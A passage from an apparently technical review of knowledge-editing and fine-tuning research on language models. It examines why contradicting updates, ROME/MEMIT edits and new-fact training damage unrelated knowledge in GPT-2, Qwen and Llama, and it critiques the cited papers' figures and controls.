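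GPT-2 small kept more than 98 per cent of its old facts when it learned new ones by changing only plastic neurons, even when 20,000 were selected. With full fine-tuning, it kept about 93 per cent. Changing randomly chosen neurons worked about as well as changing plastic ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing fewer neurons rather than from avoiding the busy ones. Changing stubborn or candidate neurons made the model forget slightly more old facts.

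Training the heavily used neurons was much more efficient, though. In the thesis, Clemente matched full fine-tuning on the new facts by training 4,000 of them, but needed about 20,000 little-used neurons to do the same.

This might have been because the most active neurons had just been trained. To check, the researchers trained one model on 10,000 facts, noted which neurons were most active, and then trained a fresh model on different facts while letting only those neurons change. The fresh model learned nearly all the facts when 8,000 of these neurons could change, but around 40 per cent when the 8,000 were neurons that had been little used. Some neurons in GPT-2 small seem to be easier to store facts in, whatever the facts are.

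In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, the neurons with the largest gradients were mostly in the attention parts, with a concentration in the first layer, and Clemente found that the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small were the least affected. This differs from the standard picture, which treats feed-forward layers as the model's memory. ROME and MEMIT change only those layers. But a large gradient doesn't prove that a neuron stores anything, so this result doesn't refute the standard picture.

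### Why the same trick failed for contradictions

The next table shows the results for contradicting updates on GPT-2 small. In every row except the first, 8,000 neurons were free to change. Each cell gives the percentage of old facts the model still recalled correctly, followed by edit success.

| Neurons trained | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
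| Candidate | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| Specific | 63.8 / 96.4 | 53.1 / 76.0 | 24.0 / 99.3 |
| Stubborn | 62.2 / 97.2 | 53.0 / 93.6 | 20.0 / 99.5 |
| Random | 82.7 / 38.0 | 50.8 / 19.3 | 19.4 / 66.3 |
| Plastic | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |

The authors conclude that contradicting updates destroy unrelated knowledge whichever neurons they train. That is clearly right at 1,000 updates, where every selection in the table kept less than a quarter of the old facts. At 10 and 100 updates, though, the conclusion understates the benefit of their own method. Training only the candidate neurons left edit success almost unchanged and kept far more old facts than full fine-tuning did. After 10 updates it lost 40 per cent of them, which is still terrible but much better than the 89 per cent lost with full fine-tuning. After 100 updates it kept more than twice as many as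 full fine-tuning.

Plastic neurons, the best choice for new facts, worked poorly here. With ten updates they look safe only because just one of the 50 edits worked. With 100 updates the model lost more than half of the old facts but learned only about 6 per cent of the contradictions, so the damage can't be just a side effect of successful edits.

Letting more plastic neurons change made the edits work but increased the damage:

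| Plastic neurons trained | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.5 / 0 | 76.0 / 0 | 34.8 / 12.5 |
| 8,000 | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| 20,000 | 73.5 / 75.2 | 31.7 / 58.6 | 7.7 / 99.6 |

With 20,000 plastic neurons and 1,000 updates, the model kept only 7.7 per cent of the old facts, less than half of what it kept when every weight could change. Restricting the update to supposedly unused neurons therefore increased forgetting. The same setting did better with ten updates, where three quarters of the edits worked and nearly three quarters of the old facts survived.

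Clemente's thesis lists some of these scores under "busy" neurons, meaning those with high totals from earlier training, but the paper lists identical scores under "candidate" neurons, defined by their gradients on the incoming facts. The paper also gives two different results for 8,000 random neurons at 1,000 updates, with 19.4 per cent of old facts kept in one table and 15.9 per cent in another. Neither inconsistency changes the overall pattern, because stubborn and candidate neurons performed similarly and both results for random neurons are bad.

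Clemente suggests two reasons why leaving the busy neurons unchanged doesn't fully protect old facts, even when the incoming facts are merely new. One is that the method doesn't really find where the old facts are. The model learned them by full fine-tuning, which could change every neuron, so neurons that look free may still carry part of them. The other is that neurons feed into one another, so even if the weights most responsible for an old fact stay fixed, signals still pass through other weights that have changed.

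The thesis also tests these explanations. Clemente set aside 20,000 neurons and froze them while the model learned the old facts. The model then learned the new facts using only neurons from this set, so no neuron changed in both rounds. The model still lost some of the old facts, which suggests that overlapping storage isn't the whole problem. It also kept fewer of them than when Clemente had simply picked little-used neurons. In a version with contradictions, separating the neurons again brought no clear advantage once enough of them could change for the edits to work.

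This is good evidence that signals passing through changed neurons cause some of the damage. It doesn't explain why contradictions cause so much more damage than new facts, since both kinds of update send signals through the same network.

### Larger models and LoRA

GPT-2 XL retained old facts better than GPT-2 small when learning new ones. It retained them well whichever neurons were updated, although updating stubborn neurons again did the most harm. The larger model had more trouble learning when only a few neurons could change. It needed a learning rate ten times as high, ten times as many neurons, or 50 passes through the facts, but it kept most of the old facts in each case.

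After training on 1,000 contradictions, however, GPT-2 XL lost a large part of the old facts with every selection of neurons, even when it failed to learn the contradictions. By the same count as for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL has about 690,000 neurons, so the largest selection in the lower range, 20,000, is about 3 per cent of the network. Training a small fraction of the model on contradictions it mostly failed to learn was apparently enough to do serious harm.

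The GPT-2 XL result also partly answers the worry about harsh settings. The authors used the best learning rate they had found for full fine-tuning of the larger model, from a search that went no higher than 0.00001. The damage still appeared, even though that rate is at least 50 times lower than the one they give for GPT-2 small. The amount of damage is harder to judge because they present these results in graphs, without a table of numbers.

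The paper gives even less detail for GPT-J, only a single scatter plot. In that plot, models kept most of their old facts after learning new ones, but not after learning contradictions. The paper reports the same tendency as in the smaller models, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

With LoRA, all three models had trouble learning the contradictions and lost old facts anyway. The LoRA comparison is useful because the authors used the same settings for new facts and contradictions. With full fine-tuning, they trained until the model had learned the material. This took twice as many passes for contradictions, so the extra training could account for some of the extra damage there.

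The authors acknowledge several limits to these experiments. They tracked only 2,000 facts, all simple CounterFact sentences, and see no easy way to track the rest of what a large model knows. They treat a contradiction as a yes-or-no matter, although real updates conflict with old knowledge to different degrees, and gradient size is only one way to measure how much a neuron matters. Clemente adds in the thesis that current tests tend to reward a model for memorizing fixed sentences.

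They nonetheless draw the broad conclusion that neural networks have a basic difficulty with contradictions. They would rather have models keep both versions of a fact with some context, as people do with Pluto, than overwrite one with the other. They also trained a classifier to spot contradictions before an update.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Clemente and colleagues called contradicting updates "catastrophically destructive" in their paper's first abstract, in February 2025, but gave no percentage there. The figure of "below 60 per cent" comes from the body of that version. The revised abstract gives a loss of up to 80 per cent of unrelated knowledge, again after 10 to 100 updates. The dblp bibliography lists the paper as a preprint, and the authors have made their code public.

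The change from "below 60 per cent" retained to "up to 80 per cent" lost is larger than it looks, because a loss of 80 per cent leaves 20 per cent.

The two figures fit different rows of the tables. "Below 60 per cent" roughly matches the results for the better neuron selections. With 8,000 candidate neurons, the model kept 59.6 per cent of the old facts after 10 updates and 54.2 per cent after 100. With stubborn and specific neurons, it kept slightly more than 60 per cent after 10 updates and about 53 per cent after 100. "Below 60 per cent" is also true of full fine-tuning, but it greatly understates the loss, because the model kept only between 11 and 24 per cent.

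For a loss of around 80 per cent after 10 to 100 updates, only full fine-tuning will do:

| Full fine-tuning, contradicting updates | Old facts lost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89.3% |
| 100 | 76.2% |
| 1,000 | 81.8% |

The loss was above 80 per cent after 10 updates and slightly below it after 100, so "up to 80 per cent" is not literally correct, but it is a fair round number for the two together. No other method in the first version's tables lost more than 68.3 per cent of the old facts between 10 and 100 updates, and that loss came with 20,000 plastic neurons and 100 updates. ROME lost 11 per cent after 10 updates and 57 per cent after 100. MEMIT lost under 4 per cent in both cases, but it stored almost none of the new facts.

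The losses closest to 80 per cent all came after 1,000 updates, which is outside the range in the abstract. The loss was 81.8 per cent with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with candidate neurons, 80.0 with stubborn neurons and 84.8 with ROME. As a single figure for most of these methods on GPT-2 small, an 80 per cent loss is better supported after 1,000 contradictions than after ten.

Clemente explains in the thesis that the model is tested on the 2,000 old facts after it has learned the new facts and before it is trained on any contradictions. Only the old facts it still gets right at that point count in later scores, so the starting score is 100 per cent by construction. In the paper, the authors describe the score as accuracy on the old facts, but the full fine-tuning numbers are identical to those in the thesis, so the same definition presumably applies. If so, the scores measure retention, the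 share of the counted facts that the model still gets right, and the losses are flip rates, the share it now gets wrong.

The 80 per cent therefore leaves out whatever the model forgot while learning the new facts. In the 1,000-fact version, between 60 per cent (the thesis figure) and 93 per cent (the paper's) of the old facts survived that round. If 18.2 per cent of those then survived the contradictions, the model kept roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the original 2,000, ignoring any that came back.

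It also means that the 80 per cent is a share of facts the authors had recently trained into the model. They did not separately track the 600 or so CounterFact facts that GPT-2 small already held, so the experiment is much better evidence about how easily a small model loses what it has just learned than about how easily it loses knowledge from its original training.

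## How training on one fact changes the answers to others

Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on contradictions of ten facts, and the model lost most of the 2,000 other facts they tracked. If we simplify the model's memory, we can use short algebra to calculate how far an edit to one fact moves the answer to another.

### One edit in a linear memory

The key-value memory that ROME assumes inside a feed-forward layer is a linear associative memory, a kind that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. In symbols:

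- k is a key, the list of numbers that stands for a subject, such as Gazi University.
- W is the grid of weights.
- W k, the grid multiplied by the key, is the value that the memory returns.
- k₁ · k₂ is the overlap of two keys, which comes from multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

If every key has length 1, two identical keys have an overlap of 1 and two keys at right angles have an overlap of 0.

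Suppose an experimenter wants the key k₁ to return a new value, v. The error, e, is the difference between that value and the one the memory returns now:

e = v − W k₁

The edit multiplies the error by k₁ᵀ, which is the key written as a row instead of a column, and adds the result to the grid:

W′ = W + e k₁ᵀ

The product e k₁ᵀ is a grid of the same size as W. Multiplying the new grid by the edited key and by some other key, k₂, gives:

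W′ k₁ = W k₁ + e (k₁ · k₁) = W k₁ + e = v

W′ k₂ = W k₂ + e (k₁ · k₂)

The edited key now returns exactly the new value. The output for the other key changes by the same error multiplied by the overlap of the two keys. In this memory, ordinary training makes the same total change in many small steps, each adding a fraction of the remaining error times k₁ᵀ.

Suppose the value is a list of scores, one for each city, and the city with the highest score is the answer. Before the edit, the Turkish Red Crescent's scores are 1 for Ankara and 0 for Glasgow. An edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow has an error of −1 for Ankara and +1 for Glasgow. If the two organizations' keys have an overlap of 0.1, the edit changes the Red Crescent's scores by a tenth of that error, to 0.9 for Ankara and 0.1 for Glasgow. The answer is still Ankara, but its lead has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Five such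 edits bring the two cities level, and a sixth changes the answer to Glasgow.

Overlap also makes an edit useful. If a reworded prompt's key has an overlap of 0.9 with the edited key, the prompt receives 90 per cent of the change. *TANSAR* (2026), which describes an editable memory for a language model, points out that the classical analysis assumed random keys with almost no overlap. A language model's keys are similar for related facts, and this similarity causes both the generalization to new wordings and the interference. Removing all overlap between keys would also stop edits from carrying over to paraphrases.

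### From one edit to a hundred

If two facts have an overlap of 0.1, an edit to one moves the output for the other by a tenth of the edit's error. A hundred such edits whose errors all point the same way move it by 100 × 0.1, or ten times the error of a single edit. This could happen if an experimenter edited the model to place a hundred organizations in Glasgow instead of Ankara.

If the errors point in random directions, most of the movement cancels. Their squared lengths add, so the typical total is √(100 × 0.1²), or one error. Moving a hundred organizations from many different cities to many others would be closer to this case.

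Both totals assume that each edit adds its full error regardless of the other edits. Suppose instead that the hundred edited keys also overlap one another by 0.1, and that the experimenter trains on all of them together until every edit fits exactly. Each edit then produces part of the change the others need, so smaller changes are enough. Both totals shrink about elevenfold, to 0.92 and 0.09 errors, but edits that agree still do ten times as much damage as edits that don't.

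Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, using a small network whose keys all share a component. When every new answer came from one half of the vocabulary, the errors aligned and the old facts' internal states all shifted together, although further training could partly reverse this shift. The shift largely cancelled out when the new answers came from the whole vocabulary.

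### Replacing an answer or filling a blank

The size of the error also depends on what the model answered before the edit. A language model turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the error is the difference between the wanted probabilities and the actual ones.

If the model gives Ankara a probability of 1 and the edit trains it to answer Glasgow, the error is −1 for Ankara and +1 for Glasgow. Its length is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.4. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 cities, the error is +0.999 for Glasgow and −0.001 for each of the others, and its length is almost exactly 1. So the initial error is about 1.4 times as long when the edit replaces a confident answer as when the model has no preferred answer.

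These figures are for the first step, but the ratio is about the same over all of training if it continues until the model gives Glasgow the probability it originally gave Ankara. Training then has to swap the two answers' scores, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, whereas filling a blank only requires raising one score. When errors point in random directions, 100 replacements therefore move other facts about as far as 200 filled blanks.

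The extra length comes from lowering Ankara's score, though, which mainly hurts other facts whose answer is Ankara. In the scoring example, five replacements tied Glasgow with Ankara for the Red Crescent. It would take ten filled blanks to do the same, because each one only raises Glasgow's score. For an organization in Paris, both kinds of edit raise Glasgow's score by the same amount and leave Paris's unchanged, so replacement is no worse than filling a blank.

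### What a real network adds

Full fine-tuning changes all of a transformer's many layers at once, so no single key represents a fact. The overlap between two prompts' gradients therefore replaces the overlap between their keys. A prompt's gradients measure how much a small change in each weight would change its scores. If two prompts' scores depend on the same weights in the same way, training on one prompt also changes the other's scores.

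*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for this, from work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. For one small training step:

change in the other prompt's log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the error on the trained prompt, defined as actual minus wanted probabilities, which is why the formula has a minus sign. K is the overlap of the two prompts' gradients. A converts changes in the other prompt's scores into changes in its log-probabilities. In the linear memory, K is k₁ · k₂. In a transformer, K changes during training, so the formula can't predict the result of a long run from measurements made at the start.

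In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected FLAN-T5, a Google model, on a multiple-choice question about research methods. The model then made a mistake on a different task, judging that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. On the research question, the correction had lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, although neither word had any chance of being the answer. About a tenth of this drop carried over to the weight-loss question, where "not" fell by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. "Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so the answer changed to "not duplicates".

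Jin and Ren then tried to predict these flips with a simplified version of the gradient overlap. The simplified version worked reasonably well on BART0, another language model, but failed on FLAN-T5. A classifier that compared learned representations of the two examples did better, but it is less useful for explaining why an answer flips.

Other researchers use overlap to study related facts, where some carry-over is desirable. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, the language he speaks may need to change too. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes the cosine of two facts' gradients as an indicator of whether an edit to one will carry over to the other. The cosine is the overlap after scaling both gradients to length one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also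 measures how close the facts' keys are, and notes that closely coupled facts cause problems when they need to move in different directions.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tests this more directly, in a model that divides its memory among separate units called experts. Editing one fact left randomly chosen unrelated facts stable. Among facts stored in the same expert as the edited one, 5 per cent changed when the cosine similarity between their internal states and those of the edited fact was below 0.2, and the share rose with the similarity.

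Unlike in the linear memory, the keys in a real network can also change. Full fine-tuning changes the early layers that produce the keys, so the model may fail to recall an old fact because its subject no longer produces the key under which the fact was stored. Real networks also normalize each internal state to a fixed size, so a large addition in one direction shrinks everything else in the state, including the part that identifies the right answer.

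### Made-up cities with familiar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied how much the keys overlapped while keeping almost everything else the same. Most of their experiments used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights.

The researchers first trained the model on 8,000 real facts that it already knew and 8,000 that it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts, held out of training, peaked at 93 per cent and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96 per cent. So learning new facts caused the damage, even though the model had no earlier answers for the training to overwrite.

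They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Others had names made from fragments of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The questions and countries were of the same kind in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts.

With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from a peak of about 98 per cent. With random identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. Replacing the real countries with made-up ones or random labels hardly changed the results, with losses at a million facts of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers.

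This is strong evidence that the model didn't simply run out of capacity, because a million facts about random identifiers should use capacity too. It also makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to guess, since both versions rewarded it equally for answering questions about unfamiliar places.

Two intermediate versions replaced one or two fragments of each made-up name with random ones. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose steadily with the similarity between the invented places and real cities, which Kaplan and colleagues measured before any fine-tuning:

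| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random fragments | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random fragment | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### Margin, learning rate and dimension

To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues use a linear memory whose scores pass through a softmax, which converts them into probabilities. They estimate the chance of losing a stored fact as:

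chance of forgetting ≈ g(m ÷ (η × √(S ÷ d)))

The function g decreases as the number in brackets increases. The margin m is the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer before training, η is the learning rate, and d is the dimension, or how many numbers are in each internal state. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the stored fact's key and each new key.

A larger margin protects a fact because it takes a larger change to replace the answer. A higher learning rate makes each change larger. More dimensions spread out the directions that represent different answers, so training toward one answer interferes less with another. Because of the square root, teaching four times as many facts at the same average squared overlap raises the risk as much as doubling the learning rate or halving the margin.

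The evidence that margin matters is good. In the experiment with real facts, Qwen 2.5-1.5B lost about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only under some sets of example prompts, compared with 13 on facts it had always answered correctly. Two models with 7 to 8 billion weights lost 18 to 19 points on the first group and 11 to 12 on the second. Their slightly smaller losses are consistent with a benefit from higher dimension, but the models differ in other ways too.

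The effect of the learning rate is less clear. The formula describes a single training step for each new fact. In a linear memory trained until the error is gone, small steps and large ones add up to the same change, so the rate shouldn't matter. In a real network, large steps could overshoot or move the keys more. In Clemente's two results for new facts, GPT-2 small forgot much less at half the learning rate, which suggests that the rate matters in practice.

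The formula also gets one comparison badly wrong if the cosines in the table measure the overlap that matters. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, because a squared cosine is never more than one. The formula therefore predicts much more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. Much of the 0.45 is probably a similarity that nearly all short place names share. Training on all the facts together can accommodate a shared component with smaller changes, as in the example with a hundred edits, but the formula adds up every change in full. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to which conditions should cause more forgetting, and the raw cosine seems too crude even for that.

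The keys did not stay fixed in these experiments either. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the direction of each held-out subject's internal state drifted in the middle layer, using one minus the cosine. Learning the question format alone produced a drift of about 5 per cent. The drift stayed at that level with random identifiers but rose to about 11 per cent with name-like places. The name-like places also changed the distances among held-out subjects, so the subjects were not just shifting together.

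### Facts arranged in a circle

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, first released in 2024, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied how an edit changes the arrangement of facts inside a model. They trained a small two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. Every entity appeared on each of three circles, and each circle had its own random order. A fact stated, for example, which entity was two steps clockwise from entity 17 on the first circle. The relations covered one to four steps in either direction on each circle, so the model had about 49,000 facts to learn.

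The trained model got between 94 and 99 per cent of them right, depending on the circle. It also answered most questions about combinations of steps it had never seen in training. When the researchers plotted its internal states, they found the entities arranged in rings.

They then used ROME to change one fact the model had right. An edit at distance one moved the answer to the entity next to the correct one, and an edit at distance four moved it four places along the circle. Edited facts were easy to separate from unrelated ones because the order of entities on one circle gave no information about the order on another.

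To measure the damage to the internal arrangement, the researchers listed the distances between the internal states of every pair of entities before the edit (D) and after it (D\*):

R = ‖D\* − D‖ ÷ ‖D‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if every pair of states stays the same distance apart, so shifting every state equally would leave R at zero even if it changed the answers.

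These are the average results for ROME:

| Distance of the edit | Accuracy lost on the edited circle | Accuracy lost on an unrelated circle | R on the unrelated circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67.0 points | 67.0 points | 21.9 |
| 3 | 77.1 points | 76.1 points | 26.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 points | 77.9 points | 28.7 |

One edit at distance two destroyed most of what the model knew, and accuracy fell as much on the unrelated circle as on the edited one. Even when the researchers used ROME to correct a fact that the model had wrong, the model lost about 22 points of accuracy on an unrelated circle. Across these corrections, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss.

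Nishi and colleagues call this damage "representation shattering". They suggest that editing methods distort the arrangement of related entities to fit a new fact, and that distant edits need more distortion. They treat the effect of distance as evidence, though not proof, that distortion causes the loss of accuracy. I think this evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it seem, because a distant edit may also need a larger change to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the errors.

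Results for three other editors also weaken the evidence for a link between distortion and accuracy. With MEMIT, the loss on an unrelated circle rose from 64 points at distance three to 70 at distance four, while R fell from 8.4 to 7.7. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, showed the same pattern. With PMET, another direct weight editor, R stayed around 6 from distance two to distance four while the loss grew from 43 to 53 points. All of these methods did little harm at distance one and a great deal at distance two, so the jump isn't specific to ROME. It is still hard to explain, because on a circle of 2,048 entities, moving two steps is only slightly farther than moving one.

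The model's small size probably made the damage worse. Each of its internal states had only 24 numbers. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.2 in 24 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With that much overlap, almost any edit will disturb almost everything else the model has learned.

Nishi and colleagues also tested larger models. Llama 3 8B represents the months of the year in a ring, and they used MEMIT to make it give wrong answers about the order. For example, the month eight months after January is September, so an edit at distance one changed the answer to August and an edit at distance three changed it to June. They made 36 edits at each distance. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The ring broke up similarly in Mamba, a language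 model with a different design. Results for cities and countries in GPT-2 XL were less clear, because the model's internal states didn't form a recognizable tree even before editing.

Later work adds some support for the idea of a distorted arrangement. Kaplan and colleagues found that the distances among held-out subjects changed, which fits the idea, although they fine-tuned the model on new facts rather than editing it directly. *ManiEdit* (2026) uses the idea to design an editor that tries to preserve the arrangement, but the paper assumes the explanation more than it tests it.

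Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a related explanation. A model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small change in a direction that hardly varies can be very large relative to the usual variation there. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B, they found the largest relative changes in these low-variation directions. Results on both edited and unrelated facts tended to be worse when the relative changes were larger.

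Part of this pattern arises simply because dividing by a tiny number gives a large one, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that the directions with little variation matter for meaning. In one layer, the direction with the most variation had 128 million times as much as the direction with the least. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't reliably resolve a ratio that large, so some of the lowest-variation directions may be little more than rounding error.

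### Which facts should fail

These explanations can all be partly right, but they imply that different facts are at risk and suggest different wrong answers. The wrong answers in the last column of this table are inferred from the mechanisms, not taken from a direct test.

| Explanation | Facts most at risk | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key overlap | Those whose subjects resemble the edited one inside the model | The answer that the edit put in |
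| Small margin | Those whose right answer was barely ahead | The previous runner-up |
| Representation shattering | Those that rely on the same internal arrangement, especially after distant edits | No particular answer |
| Amplification in quiet directions | Those that depend on directions with little normal variation | No particular answer |

Key overlap predicts, for instance, that a model which has learned that Bergadena is in Greece will start to place Milan there too, but should still get a fact about chemistry right. If edits share a direction, though, the model can get even a fact with modest overlap wrong, particularly if its answer is unlike the new ones.

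The strongest evidence against overlap as a general guide comes from *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), a second study by the pair who examined FLAN-T5. They fine-tuned the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting about 140,000 older documents. In OLMo-1B, they compared the damage with the similarity between each task and each document, measured by words, internal representations and gradients, and found that every correlation was below 0.1.

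A much simpler pattern, which multiplies one number for how fragile each document is by one number for how much damage each task does, accounted for more than half of the variation. To a large extent, the same documents were damaged whatever the model was learning. This fits margin better than overlap, although describing newer models required more complicated patterns.

The study doesn't overturn the results with invented cities. Each task contained many examples, so averaging could have hidden the effect of any particular key, and a model can get worse at predicting a document without losing a fact. But the study suggests that similarity alone will often be a poor way to find the damage. In one test, Jin and Ren did much better by checking how the new training had affected the model's performance on 30 old examples and comparing this with the damage from earlier tasks. Their forecasts of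 which other examples the model would get wrong had an F1 score of 58 out of 100, compared with about 6 for random guesses. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

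## Whether contradiction itself causes the damage

Clemente and colleagues blame the damage on contradiction. Their argument has three steps:

1. Their contradicting updates differed from their novel updates only in contradicting what the model had learned.
2. The contradicting updates destroyed far more unrelated knowledge.
3. Contradiction therefore caused the extra damage.

Under full fine-tuning, GPT-2 small kept 18 per cent of the old facts after 1,000 contradicting updates and at least 60 per cent after 1,000 novel ones. This is good evidence that contradicting updates do more damage, but weaker evidence that contradiction itself is the cause, because the two kinds of update differed in several other ways.

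### What else differed between the updates

One strength of the comparison is that the prompts had the same subjects and wording in both cases, because the contradicted facts were the same CounterFact facts that the model had just learned as new. For example, Gazi University resembles the Turkish Red Crescent equally whether the model is learning "Ankara" or "Glasgow". The odd sentences about Sylvan Myrthil and the Floating Academia belong to a separate part of the work, on detecting contradictions.

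The answers may be less well matched, because Clemente and colleagues don't report how often each one came up. If the false answers were bunched around a few cities or languages, the errors would have lined up more, which makes the damage add up faster. The main differences are these:

| | Novel updates | Contradicting updates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of facts tested | 1,000 | 10, 100 and 1,000 |
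| Passes through the facts (full fine-tuning) | 10 | 20 |
| Weight adjustments for 1,000 facts | About 320 | 640 |
| Other training since the old facts | None | One round |
| Truth of the statements | True | False |

The extra round of training could matter because the old facts that survived it may have been left with smaller margins, making them easier to lose in the next round. A fairer control would have used the third round to teach the same model another 1,000 novel facts.

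The extra passes are probably not the main explanation. Ten contradictions took only 20 weight adjustments but did far more damage than novel facts did with about 320. Contradictions also did more harm in the LoRA runs, which used the same settings for both kinds of update. But the experiments didn't control for how far each kind of update moved the weights, and the learning rate for GPT-2 small, 0.0005, was high enough that any difference in the direction or size of the adjustments could have had a large effect.

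Some of these differences are effects of contradiction. A model that already outputs "Ankara" may take longer to learn "Glasgow" than one with no answer, so a developer who needs the edit to work has to train for longer. The extra damage is then a real consequence of contradicting the model. But the broader claim about neural networks in general would be supported only if a contradiction did more harm than a novel fact that changed the model by the same amount.

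### The missing control for ten facts

The finding about 10 to 100 updates has no control, because Clemente and colleagues tested sets that small only with contradictory facts. Every run with novel facts used 1,000 of them.

This gap is serious because the ten-fact result is strange. Under full fine-tuning, ten contradictions destroyed more old facts than 1,000 did. If contradiction itself caused the damage, 1,000 contradictions should do at least as much as ten. The linear memory doesn't explain the result either, because its 1.4-fold difference in error is much too small for ten contradictions to do more damage than 1,000 novel facts.

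A more likely explanation is that ten facts make a very narrow training set. All 20 adjustments used the same ten sentences, so they probably pointed in similar directions and added up, whereas adjustments for 1,000 different facts would partly cancel out. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make this worse if it was used, because it rescales each adjustment so that a batch of ten facts can move the weights about as far as a full batch.

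If this is right, training the model on ten novel facts in the same way would also severely damage it. This is the most important experiment missing from the paper, and it would have taken little compute.

### Information that fits and information that clashes

Some evidence still suggests that contradiction matters. Clemente and colleagues found that contradicting statements produce different activations and gradients in a model before it is trained on them. They trained classifiers on simple statistics of these activations and gradients to sort statements into familiar, novel and contradicting. On the original GPT-2 small, the best of these classifiers was about 95 per cent accurate, compared with a third for guessing. A classifier that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98 per cent.

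This evidence is weaker than it seems. The novel statements were about Myrthil and the Cloud Realms, so a classifier could do well partly by detecting unusual names. A difference that a classifier can detect also doesn't necessarily cause damage.

The theory of complementary learning systems gives a better reason to suspect contradiction. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed it in 1995 to explain why the brain has both a fast and a slow memory system. In the theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly from new memories interleaved with old ones, because learning them quickly would cause catastrophic interference. However, the neocortex can take in a new memory rapidly if it fits a schema, meaning an organized body of earlier knowledge. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model of how memories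 move between brain regions that also allows for this exception.

McClelland tested this exception with artificial neural networks in 2013. The networks quickly learned new information that was consistent with what they had already learned, with little harm to old knowledge. Quickly learning inconsistent information led to catastrophic interference. In 2020, McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen explained the pattern mathematically, using simplified networks. A network can rapidly learn whatever part of a new item lies along dimensions it already uses, but it must gradually learn any part that needs a new dimension, through training interleaved with old items.

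This looks like good support for Clemente and colleagues, but "inconsistent" means something different here. Suppose a network has learned that birds fly and fish swim, and then learns about penguins. It had no earlier answer about penguins, so nothing it learns about them is a contradicting update. The penguin clashes with a general pattern instead. A statement can clash with a pattern without replacing an answer, and the reverse is also possible:

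| | Fits the general pattern | Clashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | An unfamiliar actress from Paris speaks French | An unfamiliar metal melts when it is cooled |
| Replaces an earlier answer | A country has a new prime minister | The Space Needle is in Paris |

The novel facts in the 2025 comparison were true, so most belong in the top left. A person with a French name usually did speak French, and learning this strengthens a pattern that the old facts also rely on. The contradictions were false and belong mostly in the bottom right. The comparison therefore can't show whether replacing an answer or breaking a pattern caused the damage. If breaking patterns is the cause, true updates about new prime ministers should be fairly safe even though they contradict the model's old answers.

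### Surprising texts

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied a related property, how surprising a text is to the model. They built a dataset, Outlandish, of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". The texts range from true facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words.

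In each experiment, the researchers mixed one of these texts into otherwise ordinary training, where it filled one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then tested the model on prompts that shared the keyword's theme but had no logical connection to the text. After a model learned a passage about hurricanes that ended by associating joy with vermilion, it began to give vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

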